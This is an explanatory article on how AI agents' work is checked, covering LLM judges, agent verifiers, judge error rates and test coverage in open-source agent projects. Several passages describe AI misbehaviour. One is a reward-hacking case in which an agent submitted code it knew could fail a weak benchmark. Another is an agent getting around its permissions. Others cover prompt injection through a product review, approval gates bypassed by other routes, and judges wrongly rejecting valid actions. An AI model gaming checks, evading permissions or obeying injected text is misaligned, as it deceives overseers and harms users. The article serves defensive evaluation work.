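A review in a fresh conversation clearly beat a second review in the same conversation, but it did not clearly beat a single review. Song first reported an advantage over both, then withdrew part of the claim after finding that the records of one run might not be genuine model output. Because Song planted the errors, the experiment can't show whether a model overlooks mistakes it made itself. Every arrangement missed more than 70% of the errors, so a fresh conversation doesn't remove the need for better evidence.

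To check the refund, a fresh judge still needs the customer's message and the order record, but the developer can leave out the agent's reasoning, as Anthropic does for its command classifier.

### Scoring several attempts

To choose among attempts, a judge has to rank them, and whole-number scores often tie. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, reduce ties by using the probabilities behind the score. The model receives a task, two recorded runs and a criterion, and rates each run from 1 to 20. Instead of taking the most probable score, the program calculates the average score weighted by probability:

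*score* = Σ *P(v)* × *v*

Suppose the model gives the first run a 60% chance of a 14 and a 40% chance of a 10, and gives the second run chances of 90% and 10%. An ordinary judge would give both runs a 14. The weighted scores are 12.4 and 13.6, so the second run wins. The program then averages over several criteria and repeated evaluations. It also puts each run first in one comparison and second in another, because models can favour one position.

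On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, ordinary scoring gave both runs the same score in 27% of comparisons. Using a finer scale raised the share of pairs in which the successful run scored higher from 73.1% to 77.5%, and combining three criteria gave 78.3%. This is better than the 50% expected from random choice, but the method still picks the failed run in more than a fifth of pairs. It also judges only the recorded text, which may lack the evidence needed to tell the two runs apart.

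### A separate agent that inspects the result

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, give the job to a group of agents that can open the files and run programs. Six model roles do the checking, and ordinary code awards the verdict:

1. The program collects the task, the record of the run, the final answer and a copy of the environment the agent left behind.
2. An extractor turns the run into a graph of claims, in which each claim points to the claims it relies on. It works before any check has run, so the results can't influence which claims it lists.
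3. A compiler writes the checks for each claim. For the final claim, that the task is done, it gets only the task and basic information about the starting state. An agent therefore can't redefine success as "the provided tests pass".
4. A critic looks for a case in which every check would pass although the claim is false, or a check would fail although the claim is true. The compiler then repairs the list.
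5. For each check, one model proposes a procedure, another runs it, and a third audits whether the procedure was sufficient and the evidence sound.
6. Fixed code combines the audited results into a verdict and saves them with the evidence as a certificate.

The code distinguishes evidence in the agent's record from evidence in the final state, and applies these rules to the final claim:

| Verdict | Condition |
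|---|---|
| Verified | Every check passed with conclusive evidence, at least some of it from the final state |
| Supported | Every check passed, but some evidence is weaker, such as a careful reading of the code |
| Partial | Every check that ran passed, but the environment made at least one impossible |
| Unverified | A check broke down, or all the evidence comes from the agent's record |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that a required condition is false |

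In the refund case, the record includes the response "succeeded" from `issue_refund`. If the certificate relied only on that response, the verdict would be "unverified". To verify the refund, the verifier would have to read the provider's list of refunds.

A crashed role or malformed answer never counts as evidence, so the system fails closed. But models still interpret the task, write the checks and audit the results. If the compiler overlooks a requirement, the code can apply its rules correctly and still verify faulty work.

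### Results, mistakes and cost

Sun and colleagues first used the verifier to choose among five recorded runs for each of 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The choice mattered in only 36 tasks, where some runs had passed and others had failed.

| Method | Correct choice, all 89 tasks | Correct choice, 36 mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier with GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier with DeepSeek V4 Flash, as its developers reported | About 78 | About 28 |
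| Agent-as-a-Verifier with GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| Perfect choice | 86 | 36 |

The paper emphasises the six-task lead over the scoring method with the same model. That comparison puts the scoring method at a disadvantage, because Luna didn't provide the token probabilities it relies on. The lead is only about two tasks over the version that had them, which is too few to establish which method is better. The evaluation also gave credit when a passing run tied for first place. This favours a method with a few broad verdicts, which produce more ties, even though a user would still have to pick one of the tied runs.

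In a second experiment, an agent submitted claims to the verifier while it worked, and the verifier returned counterexamples to the false ones. On the first two benchmarks in the table, if the agent tried to finish without a certificate, a hook also sent it back to work, up to three times for each final claim.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without the verifier | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
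| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym, triggering known software flaws | 50 | 37 | 45 |

Across the three benchmarks, the agent solved 30 tasks only with the verifier and 9 only without it, a split that chance would rarely produce. In one mathematics problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by only about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for a numerical comparison to detect. The verifier showed by analysis that this answer was wrong, and the agent then found the right one. But each task ran only once per version. The agent without the verifier also didn't get the same extra computation, so some of the gain may come from working longer.

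The verifier also caught a fault that the benchmark had missed. An agent had to write a fast program for a matrix calculation, and the benchmark tested the program's accuracy on only one random matrix of each size. After trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier found a two-by-two matrix with huge entries for which the program gave a wrong result. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. The agent submitted the program even though its own stress test had exposed a similar failure, but nothing in the example shows that the agent wrote the faulty code to fool the benchmark.

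The six wrong choices in the first experiment had three causes, with two tasks each:

- The verifier checked the result against data that the agent itself had produced. This is like confirming a refund from the agent's notes.
- It read the task too literally. In one case, it rejected a correct program for importing a basic Python module because the task named only three other libraries.
- It couldn't run the decisive check, for example because the check needed a large image model.

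Sun and colleagues repeated some of the failed cases with another model, GPT-5.6 Terra. In one, Luna had accepted an answer based on the agent's own faulty ranking of documents, but Terra ran checks and gave a "partial" verdict. In another, Luna had rejected a correct run because the record was corrupted and a version number was missing. Terra found other evidence of the version and accepted the run. But a second judge offers little protection when both models make the same error. Luna and Terra both accepted a database repair after checking it against the agent's own repaired copy, and both made the mistake about the Python module.

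Such checking is slow. Producing one Terminal-Bench run cost about $0.02 and took three minutes, while certifying it took tens of minutes. The scoring method needed about five comparisons per task, each lasting seconds. Using the verifier during the work made runs about ten times longer. That delay could be acceptable for a large code change, but it is too long for a customer waiting for a $20 refund.

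### Judges that send work back

A lighter design judges every step against a short list. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives*, do this in a system called HEART. One model plans the tool calls, another fills in the values, and a verifier examines each result on four criteria:

| Criterion | Question for the refund |
|---|---|
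| Task completion | Does the result achieve the aim of this step? |
| Argument consistency | Do the order and amount fit the customer's intention and the schema? |
| Execution validity | Did the tool run without an error and return the expected fields? |
| Constraint satisfaction | Did the call respect the shop's rules and permissions? |

If any criterion fails, the verifier sends the planner a diagnosis, and the planner writes a new plan, up to three times. HEART passed 75.1% of ToolBench tasks with the verifier and 47.6% without it. On NESTFUL, which tests chains of dependent calls, the share of fully correct sequences rose from 15% to 44%.

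These figures don't isolate the value of the verdicts, because removing the verifier also removed every chance to try again. The results without the verifier are identical to those with the number of new plans set to zero. A fairer control would make the planner revise its work without a diagnosis. In the JevAct experiments, one model got the full benefit from this kind of revision alone.

HEART would also need changes before it handled refunds. Its verifier receives the tool's result, the planned step and the schema. These inputs don't include the customer's message, although one criterion concerns the customer's intention. Because the verifier runs after the tool, wrongly rejecting a completed refund could lead the planner to request a second one.

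Judging the call before it runs avoids the second problem, but a judge that rejects too many calls can make the agent worse. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired a customer-service agent based on Qwen3-32B with different judges. Each judge reviewed every proposed action and sent rejected ones back for revision.

| Judge | Solved in a single run | Solved in all four runs |
|---|---|---|
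| None | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.1% | 3.4% |
| Trained judge, 4 billion parameters | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| Trained judge, 8 billion parameters | 30.4% | 19.5% |

GPT-4.1's false reject rate works out at about 66%, compared with 18% and 15% for the small trained judges. The unnecessary objections lengthened conversations and made the agent revise repeatedly. To train the small judges, Saeidi and colleagues had a group of models label the actions in 2,500 practice runs and explain each label. These judges made the agent more consistent but did not raise its success rate in a single run. The general models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, so a current model may reject fewer valid actions, but a developer should measure its false reject rate before letting it block actions.

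### How often judges are wrong

Newer judges still accept a lot of failed work when they have little evidence. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) gave three models the description of a software issue and an agent's patch, but didn't let them run anything. The patches came from 35 versions of a coding agent, each tested on 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified.

| Judge | False accepts, median | Range across agents | False rejects, median |
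|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |

Li counted a patch as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests. Those tests also give some wrong results, so the true error rates may differ somewhat, but they are far too high for a judge to replace the tests.

The ranges are wide partly because the agents differ in ability. On the same issues, the judges' false accept rates were 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. Failed patches from a good agent probably look more like correct ones. If a team upgrades its agent, the same judge that worked well before may therefore let more errors through.

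Judges made fewer false accepts on web tasks that experts had labelled. Across 14 model judges, the false-accept rate averaged 12.4% on tasks that no other agent had solved and 23–26% on the rest.

An agent's confident final message may also cause false accepts. Advani found that such messages can mislead judges in customer-service tasks. Li tested this with coding agents by adding the final message to a random subset of the judges' prompts, and it did not increase false accepts. The two results are compatible, because a judge of code can read the patch itself, while the final message may be the most prominent evidence in a support conversation.

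Evidence that judges prefer their own model's work is mixed too. In Li's analysis of the web tasks, a Claude judge accepted Claude's failed runs 5.7 points more often than other agents' failed runs on the same tasks, while a Llama judge accepted Llama's failed runs 7.9 points less often. Only 3 of 14 such comparisons showed a clear difference. Using a judge from another developer is an easy precaution, but these results give little reason to expect a large gain.

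Sometimes the judge finds a problem but the surrounding program does not act on it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the automatic gate stopped none of them. The judge could score only customer intent, brand voice and personalisation. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation, and 113 of them were recorded under "brand voice". A low brand voice score had no effect, because the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules.

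### Calibrating a judge against people

To measure a judge's error rates, the shop needs people to label a sample of real runs. A workable procedure is:

1. Draw the runs at random. If failures are rare, include more of the runs that are likely to have failed, and record how likely each run was to enter the sample so that the results can be weighted.
2. Have at least two people label each run without knowing the judge's verdict, then discuss their disagreements.
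3. Calculate the false accept and false reject rates separately.
4. Use some of the labelled runs to improve the criteria, and keep the others for the final measurement.
5. Repeat the measurement when the agent, the judge or the prompt changes.

People also disagree when they judge an agent's work. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that two to four people labelled each of 931 runs, and that pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time. An LLM judge that matches one person's labels at that rate may be about as reliable as a second person.

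The information the reviewers receive affects what the study measures. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gave three experts the same material as the judge, including the database changes. This tests the judge's reasoning fairly, but it can't detect errors caused by missing evidence. If the shop's judge has no access to the provider's refund list, the human reviewers should have it, or they and the judge may both accept a refund that never went through.

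High agreement figures can also come from easier conditions. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a judge matched human labels on 48 of 50 results, but its prompt included the correct answers, which a live judge doesn't have. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports almost perfect agreement on whether agents had met their subgoals, but it counted every case that people found ambiguous as agreement with the judge.

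Once the shop knows the error rates, it can estimate the agent's true success rate from the share of runs the judge accepts:

*success rate* = (*share accepted* − *false accept rate*) / (*share of correct runs accepted* − *false accept rate*)

The formula works only if the judge's error rates haven't changed. Suppose the judge accepts 78% of correct runs and 40% of failed ones. The shop then upgrades to an agent whose failures are more convincing, so the judge accepts 60% of them. If the new agent succeeds in 60% of runs, the judge accepts about 71%. With the old error rates, the formula gives a success rate of 81%, which is further from the true 60% than the uncorrected 71%.

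In Li's coding data, when Li corrected the scores of new agent versions using the judge's error rates on previous versions, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that a judge's error rates can't in general be carried over from one agent to another, and recommends auditing a random sample of the new agent's runs.

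The judge may then save little human work. When Li compared two agent versions using 80 tasks with known results, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only 5%.

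## What agent projects check in practice

A framework's documentation shows which checks developers could add, but not how many developers add them. Researchers have studied public code to find out, since controls and tests are visible there.

### Controls in 157 open-source agents

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 agent projects on GitHub as they stood in May 2026. Each had at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and let a model take actions such as running commands or editing files. Almost half were coding tools. The others included personal assistants, research agents and agents that control a browser.

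The researchers read each project's code, settings, documentation and tests, and sorted what they found into four layers:

| Layer | What it covers | In the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Execution surfaces | Ways to start the agent, and ways it can act | The chat window, `issue_refund`, `send_email` |
| Safeguards | Controls that limit, approve or monitor actions | `refund_allowed`, an employee's approval |
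| Testing artifacts | Tests, benchmarks and simulated attacks | A test that a second $149 refund fails |
| Risk scenarios | Paths from a model's decision or untrusted text to something sensitive | A customer's message that leads to a refund on a stranger's order |

Safeguards were counted if they were visible in the project, but were not tested to see whether they worked. A sandbox setting therefore counts even if the sandbox would not contain a harmful command.

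| What the agent can do | Projects | With approval or authorisation | With sandboxing or isolation | With permission rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands | 148 | 93% | 70% | 66% |
| Read or write files | 153 | Not given | 70% | 66% |
| Send data over a network | 156 | 92% | Not given | 65% |
| Control a browser | 119 | 92% | Not given | 72% |

The approval figures are less reassuring than they look because the category is much broader than an approval gate. It includes Cherry Studio, an AI application that requires a secret token before another program can use certain local functions, which identifies the caller without anyone judging the action. The table also gives the share of projects that have both the ability and the control somewhere in their code, but the control may not cover every use of the ability.

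Of the 148 projects whose agents can run commands, 45 had no visible sandbox. In one of them, HexStrike AI, a request could reach the host computer's command line without a login.

### Several routes to the same power

In 152 of the 157 projects, an agent had more than one way to take the same kind of action. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, can use file tools, a shell, a browser and tools from MCP servers. If only the file tools required confirmation, the agent might still act through the others without it, as with the hook that guards `.env` files but misses shell commands.

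A command that needs approval in an interactive session may run without it in an automatic mode or a setup script. Dai and colleagues found paths that skip approval in this way in 123 projects, including OpenAI's Codex.

The researchers conclude that controls are often uneven across such routes, but they did not count the projects that had left a route unprotected. They counted 152 projects in which this could happen, and they describe their risk scenarios as situations to review, not confirmed vulnerabilities. They used a language model to help find the relevant files. People checked the results, but the study doesn't report how often two reviewers agreed, so the percentages are best read as approximate.

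They recommend attaching each control to what it protects instead of to one interface, and writing, for each route, a test that fails if someone removes the control. The shop could request a forbidden refund through the chat, its employees' dashboard and any other tool that can reach the payment provider, and check that every request fails.

### Tests of limits, attacks and longer tasks

Most of the 157 projects had tests, but few had tests for deliberate attacks:

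| Kind of test | Projects |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tests of functions, settings and interfaces | 137 (87.3%) |
| Tests of security or safety limits | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 (49.7%) |
| Prompt injection or other adversarial tests | 8 (5.1%) |

Browser Use, a browser agent, has good examples of tests of limits. They check that the agent can't open a blocked website, even if someone adds login text to the address to get past the filter. Gemini CLI evaluates whether the agent chooses the expected sequence of tools in longer tasks. The third row includes both such evaluations and ordinary benchmarks, so fewer than half of the projects visibly test for failures that develop over several steps.

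Prompt injection is an attack in which a web page, file or tool result contains instructions that the user never gave. For example, a product review might include an instruction for the shop's agent to refund the reviewer in full. Dai and colleagues identified 45 projects in which untrusted text could influence a later action, and 44 of them (97.8%) had no adversarial tests.

### Which parts of an agent developers test

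Tests show which parts of an agent, including its runtime checks, a developer has tried out. For *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 16,000 test functions from 39 frameworks and 111,000 from 439 applications built on them, then sorted a random sample of 759 by hand.

| Part of the agent | Share of framework tests | Share of application tests |
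|---|---|---|
| Tools, databases and data handling | 30% | 39% |
| The language model | 5% | 5% |
| Prompts | About 1% | About 1% |

The study groups guardrails with timeouts, rate limits and access controls, and gives no separate figure for guardrails. This group was among the four most tested, along with tools, workflows, and logs and outputs. Together, the four groups accounted for 65% of the framework tests and 76% of the application tests.

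Developers mostly test the parts that give the same result every time. Between a fifth and a quarter of the tests used a stand-in for something the code depends on, such as a fake model with a fixed reply. Such tests can check whether `issue_refund` rejects a bad amount, but not how often a real model would request one. 27% of framework tests and 23% of application tests checked that the program handles bad input or errors properly, compared with about 8% in ordinary software.

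DeepEval, a library that uses a model to judge outputs in tests, appeared in 1.1% of the application tests and in none of the framework tests. Cost may be one reason. Hasan and colleagues cite a price of almost $79 per 1,000 evaluations with a top reasoning model.

The lack of prompt tests matters because a provider can update a model without warning. In the study's hypothetical example, a home assistant turns on the lights when someone says it is too dark to read. After an update, the assistant asks whether to turn on a lamp. The developer hasn't changed any code, so the ordinary tests still pass.

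But the 1% figure probably understates how much attention prompts get. The researchers collected only Python functions that follow the usual naming rules for tests, so they would have missed a separate evaluation script. This also explains how prompts can appear in so few tests when half of Dai's projects have evaluations or benchmarks. Dai counts any project with at least one evaluation, while Hasan counts individual tests, and a project may have thousands of ordinary ones.

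The application figures also mostly reflect large projects. Ten of them contained about 70% of all the test functions, and the researchers sampled each project in proportion to its number of tests, so the results are weak evidence about a typical small agent.

### How much of the checking code the tests reach

A project can have thousands of tests that never run its most important checks. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) therefore ran the existing tests of ten large open-source agents and measured which code those tests ran, focusing on code that depends on a model's output. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines in that code.

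Of 700 randomly sampled decisions in this code (points where the program takes one path or another), 47% checked whether some data was present and had the right structure. Another 33% compared a value or a text pattern, 15% checked a size or limit, and only 4% applied a policy about what the agent may do.

They considered a decision fully tested if the tests had triggered every outcome. For `refund_allowed`, that would require at least one accepted refund and one rejected refund. The categories in this table overlap:

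| Decision | Fully tested |
|---|---|
| Applying a policy | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Handling a tool request | 63 of 165 (38%) |
| Checking presence or structure | 22% |
| Handling a tool's result | 16 of 87 (18%) |
| Recovering from an error | 9 of 51 (18%) |
| Coordinating steps and agents | 14 of 98 (14%) |

Even the 50% figure for policies may overstate how well they are tested. Policies are easy to test because a developer can replace the rule with a fixed "allow" or "deny", but such a test shows only that the program follows the decision, not that the rule is correct. The low figure for error recovery is more worrying for an agent that moves money, because faulty recovery can issue a second refund when the reply to the first request is lost.

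The researchers made small changes to the code to find out whether the tests would detect a fault. For example, replacing `<=` with `<` in the refund rule would block a full refund of $149, but a test with a $20 refund would still pass. On average, the existing tests caught 34% of the changes. About 38% of the changes were in code that no test ran, and 26% were in code that the tests ran without detecting the fault.

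The share of changes caught ranged from 4% in RD-Agent, a research agent, to 71% in Kimi Code, a coding agent. Kimi Code's developers had built reusable fake models and servers, which made it easier to test unusual sequences of events. Xiong and colleagues then used a model to write more tests for the ten agents. These exposed 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown, and the agents' developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper appeared.

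### What developers say goes wrong

Developers' complaints can reveal problems that their tests don't cover. For *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,575 agent projects and 8,710 related discussions from GitHub, up to July 2025. They used GPT-4 to summarise the discussions and checked 500 of the summaries by hand.

One of the most common problems was that agents didn't stop properly. In about 8% of cases, agents or tools kept calling themselves or each other until the run reached a limit. Most of these loops were between an agent and an external tool, often because the program kept no record of earlier calls. A turn limit ends the loop, but it doesn't give the customer an answer or undo any refunds or emails already sent.

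Tool errors were also common, including refused permissions, rate limits and missing software libraries. The study's figures for these problems are inconsistent. It attributes 25.6% of problems to stopping in one place and 21.6% in another, and its figure for tool problems is either 14% or 25.6%. The safest conclusion is that both problems were frequent. Validation has no category of its own, but it appears in the comparison of ten frameworks, for which the researchers collected a further set of discussions:

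| Framework | Problem reported |
|---|---|
| CrewAI | Task templates did not validate parameters |
| BabyAGI | Developers had to write the stopping logic themselves |
| AutoGen | About 31% of projects had errors when they connected their own tools |
| LlamaIndex | Parallel tool calls often failed |
| LangChain | A new version of Pydantic broke many installations |

The frameworks have changed since then, so the table is a poor guide to choosing one today. It is more useful as a list of things to test after an upgrade.

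Among the quarter of projects with the most stars, 96% combined two or more agent frameworks or related tools. A hook in one framework may not run when another framework calls the tool, which is another reason to put the most important checks inside the tool itself.

### Where the three large samples agree

The three largest studies counted different things:

| Study | Sample | Unit counted | Most common | Rare or troublesome |
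|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 157 agents, May 2026 | Projects | Approval or authorisation, ordinary tests | Adversarial tests |
| Hasan and colleagues | 39 frameworks and 439 applications, mid-2025 | Test functions | Tests of tools and data handling | Tests of prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,575 projects, to July 2025 | Developer discussions | Not measured | Stopping, tool errors, incompatible versions |

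The three studies agree that the weak point is behaviour that develops over several steps. Developers test individual functions well, but many of the reported problems arise when a model reacts to a tool's result and then acts again. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because all three used popular public projects, and six of Wang's ten frameworks are also in Hasan's sample. None of the studies measured whether missing tests cause more failures in use.

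Dai's categories of safeguards cover approval, isolation, permissions, secrets, plugins and browser access. None covers code that reads the state of the world after an action, so the study can't show how many agents confirm that a refund exists before reporting it.

### Private and deployed agents

A public repository doesn't show which settings a company switches on, what its payment provider checks, or whether an employee reads each request before clicking "approve". Private agents may have stricter rules than any on GitHub, or none. Researchers have to ask the people who run these agents what they check.

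Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, did this between April and November 2025, and published the results at a machine learning conference in 2026. They received 306 survey responses, of which 86 concerned agents in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 teams. Only 31 respondents with deployed agents answered the question about how they evaluate them:

| Method | Share of 31 respondents |
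|---|---|
| People check the outputs | 74% |
| A model judges them | 52% |
| Rules check them | 42% |

Respondents could choose several methods, and their answers cover checks both during development and in use. Every interviewed team that used a model judge also used human reviewers. Some teams sent outputs to an expert when the judge had low confidence and also reviewed a random sample of the remaining outputs.

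Many teams also limit what the agent can do, so that less needs checking. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates software outages and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to carry it out. The equivalent for the shop would be an agent that prepares refunds for an employee to issue.

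Teams used frameworks less than the public projects suggest. Of the survey respondents who answered the question about frameworks, 61% used one, but 17 of the 20 interviewed teams had written their own agent loop. Those teams have to build any hooks and approval gates themselves.

The researchers recruited respondents largely through their own networks and events, and the respondents described their own systems, so the percentages may not represent deployed agents in general. But the interviews suggest that uneven control across routes also occurs outside public code. One team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, and found that the agent could still get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

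## How checking changes reliability

Most deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, but errors can build up even over that many. If each step is right 95% of the time and the steps are independent, all ten are right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

Suppose a check after each step catches 80% of errors and the agent then retries once. A step ends well if the first attempt is right, or if the check catches a wrong attempt and the second one is right:

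*step success* = 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988

Ten such steps all succeed with probability 0.988¹⁰, or about 89%.

This calculation ignores false rejects. If the check also rejects 10% of correct steps, and the run stops when the check rejects both attempts at a step, the success rate falls to 97.0% per step and 74% for the whole run, which cancels about half of the gain.

### Checking a whole attempt

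The same reasoning applies to a check on finished work. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt is right, *a* the probability that the check accepts right work, and *f* the probability that it accepts wrong work. The check accepts right work in a share *pa* of all attempts and wrong work in a share (1 − *p*)*f*, so:

*share of accepted work that is right* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* = 0.7, *a* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.2, this gives 0.665 / 0.725, or about 92%. But the check rejects 27.5% of attempts, so the agent has to retry to complete more tasks. With up to three attempts per task, the share of tasks that end correctly is 0.665 × (1 + 0.275 + 0.275²), or about 90%.

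If *f* equals *a*, the check accepts right and wrong work at the same rate. The formula then reduces to *p*, so accepted work is no better than unchecked work. The table compares this case with others.

| Arrangement | Ends right | Ends wrong | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 70.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Check, one attempt | 66.5% | 6.0% | 27.5% |
| Check, up to three independent attempts | 89.8% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
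| Same, but the agent always fails the same 30% of tasks | 70.0% | 14.6% | 15.4% |
| Useless check (*a* = *f* = 0.6), up to three attempts | 65.5% | 28.1% | 6.4% |

The fourth row shows the effect of correlated errors. If the agent misreads the refund policy, it will probably misread it again when it retries. If it does, retrying can't produce a right answer but gives the wrong one two more chances to pass, and the share of accepted work that is right falls from 92% to 83%. A fixed rule that rejects a wrong answer once will reject it every time, which prevents the extra false accepts but makes the retries pointless. The agent and its judge can also make correlated errors. If both misread the policy in the same way, *f* is highest on the tasks the agent gets wrong.

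The calculation also assumes that the program can discard a rejected attempt. If each attempt issues a refund and the check runs afterwards, a wrong first attempt has already sent the wrong amount. If the check rejects a correct refund, the retry pays the customer again. The task then succeeds only if the first attempt is right and the check accepts it, which happens 66.5% of the time, compared with 70% without any check. Running the check before the payment restores the 89.8% success rate. An idempotency key would prevent the double payment but not the wrong amount.

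### Success every time and success at least once

A support agent has to succeed every time a customer makes the same kind of request. To measure this, the customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that all *k* independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. An older measure for generated code, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. It suits code because tests can often identify a version that works.

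If *c* of *n* runs of a task succeed, the estimates for that task are:

*pass^k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

*pass@k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in three of four runs. Three of the six possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

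Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on these measures:

| Agent | One run | All four runs | At least one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 75% chance on every task | 75% | 32% | 99.6% |
| Always solves three-quarters of tasks and never solves the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Checking and retrying could help a great deal when an agent fails a task only some of the time. An agent that fails the same task on every attempt needs better instructions, better tools or a better model. With up to *k* independent attempts, even a perfect checker could not raise the success rate above pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

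Real agents fall between these extremes. The customer-service agent in Saeidi and colleagues' tests solved 31.7% of tasks in a single run and 11.5% in all four runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only about 1% in all four, so it must have solved some tasks fairly reliably.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these tests to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^k by the single-run rate. For Saeidi's agent, this ratio is 0.36 without a judge and 0.64 with the larger trained judge, even though the judge slightly lowered single-run success. A high ratio doesn't mean that an agent solves most of its tasks, because one that always solves the same tenth and fails the rest has a perfect ratio of 1.

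Runs that crash or stop early have to count as failures. Otherwise, a check that halts doubtful runs could raise the score just by removing them. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) keeps such runs in the total. To estimate uncertainty, it resamples whole tasks with all their runs, since several runs of one task provide little information about other tasks.

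### How consistent current models are

Strong models can still be inconsistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants.

| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96–98% |
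| Right consistently, across repeated tries and variants | 85.8% on average (80.5–92.4%) |
| Right when one success in four was enough | 100% |

Across all 18 models, the gap between the last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The models could therefore nearly always find the right answer, and a good checker could in principle have recovered most of the failures.

These rates probably overstate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The test also uses single questions without tools, so it doesn't measure how errors build up over an agent's run. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. If the shop's agent decides refunds from photos of broken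 headphones, its judgment of the photos probably needs a check more than its reading of the order does.

*τ-bench* measures agents more directly. Its long conversations let researchers study how errors accumulate, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) ran 18 *τ-bench* retail tasks three times each with four OpenAI models. The newest, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in about 76% of runs when it worked through one assistant that held all the tools, and in 65% when six assistants shared the tools and it had to find out who could do what. The difference could be due to chance. Because Hsu and Lu chose the tasks for this comparison, neither figure estimates the score on the whole benchmark.

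A check can make an agent much more consistent. For example, JevAct roughly doubled the share of telecom tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all three runs.

### Verification failures in multi-agent systems

The most widely used classification of agent failures comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They collected 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks for multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide a task. They developed 14 types of failure from 150 of the runs with the help of expert annotators, then used a model judge to label more runs.

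Three of the types concern verification:

| Failure | Example in the shop | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | The agent closes the case before it issues the refund | 6.2% |
| Missing or incomplete check | The agent never looks up whether the refund exists | 8.2% |
| Wrong check | The agent compares the refund with the wrong order and approves it | 9.1% |

Together they make up 23.5% of the recorded failures. The share of failed runs that better checks would save may differ, because a run can contain several failures and an error that is caught still has to be repaired successfully. A good check might also catch errors classified under other headings, such as an ignored instruction.

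Labels for why a run failed are uncertain. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without an error message, which makes the cause hard to identify. Model judges given the same answers and definitions sometimes disagreed about why a run had failed.

"Stopping early" also covers different problems. Hsu and Lu divide it into three cases: the agent never asked for a fact it needed, asked but didn't get it, or had everything it needed and still didn't act. A final check might prompt the agent to act in the third case, but in the first it would have to identify the missing fact. They also added a category for runs in which every required action was correct but the task still failed. Fixed code assigned these labels from the event logs, which avoids disagreements between judges. However, the code can't determine whether a missing fact was due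 to a poor question from the agent or a poor reply from a simulated participant.

### Why a link with failure does not prove a cause

Wrong checks are much more common in failed runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied Cemri's categories to three models:

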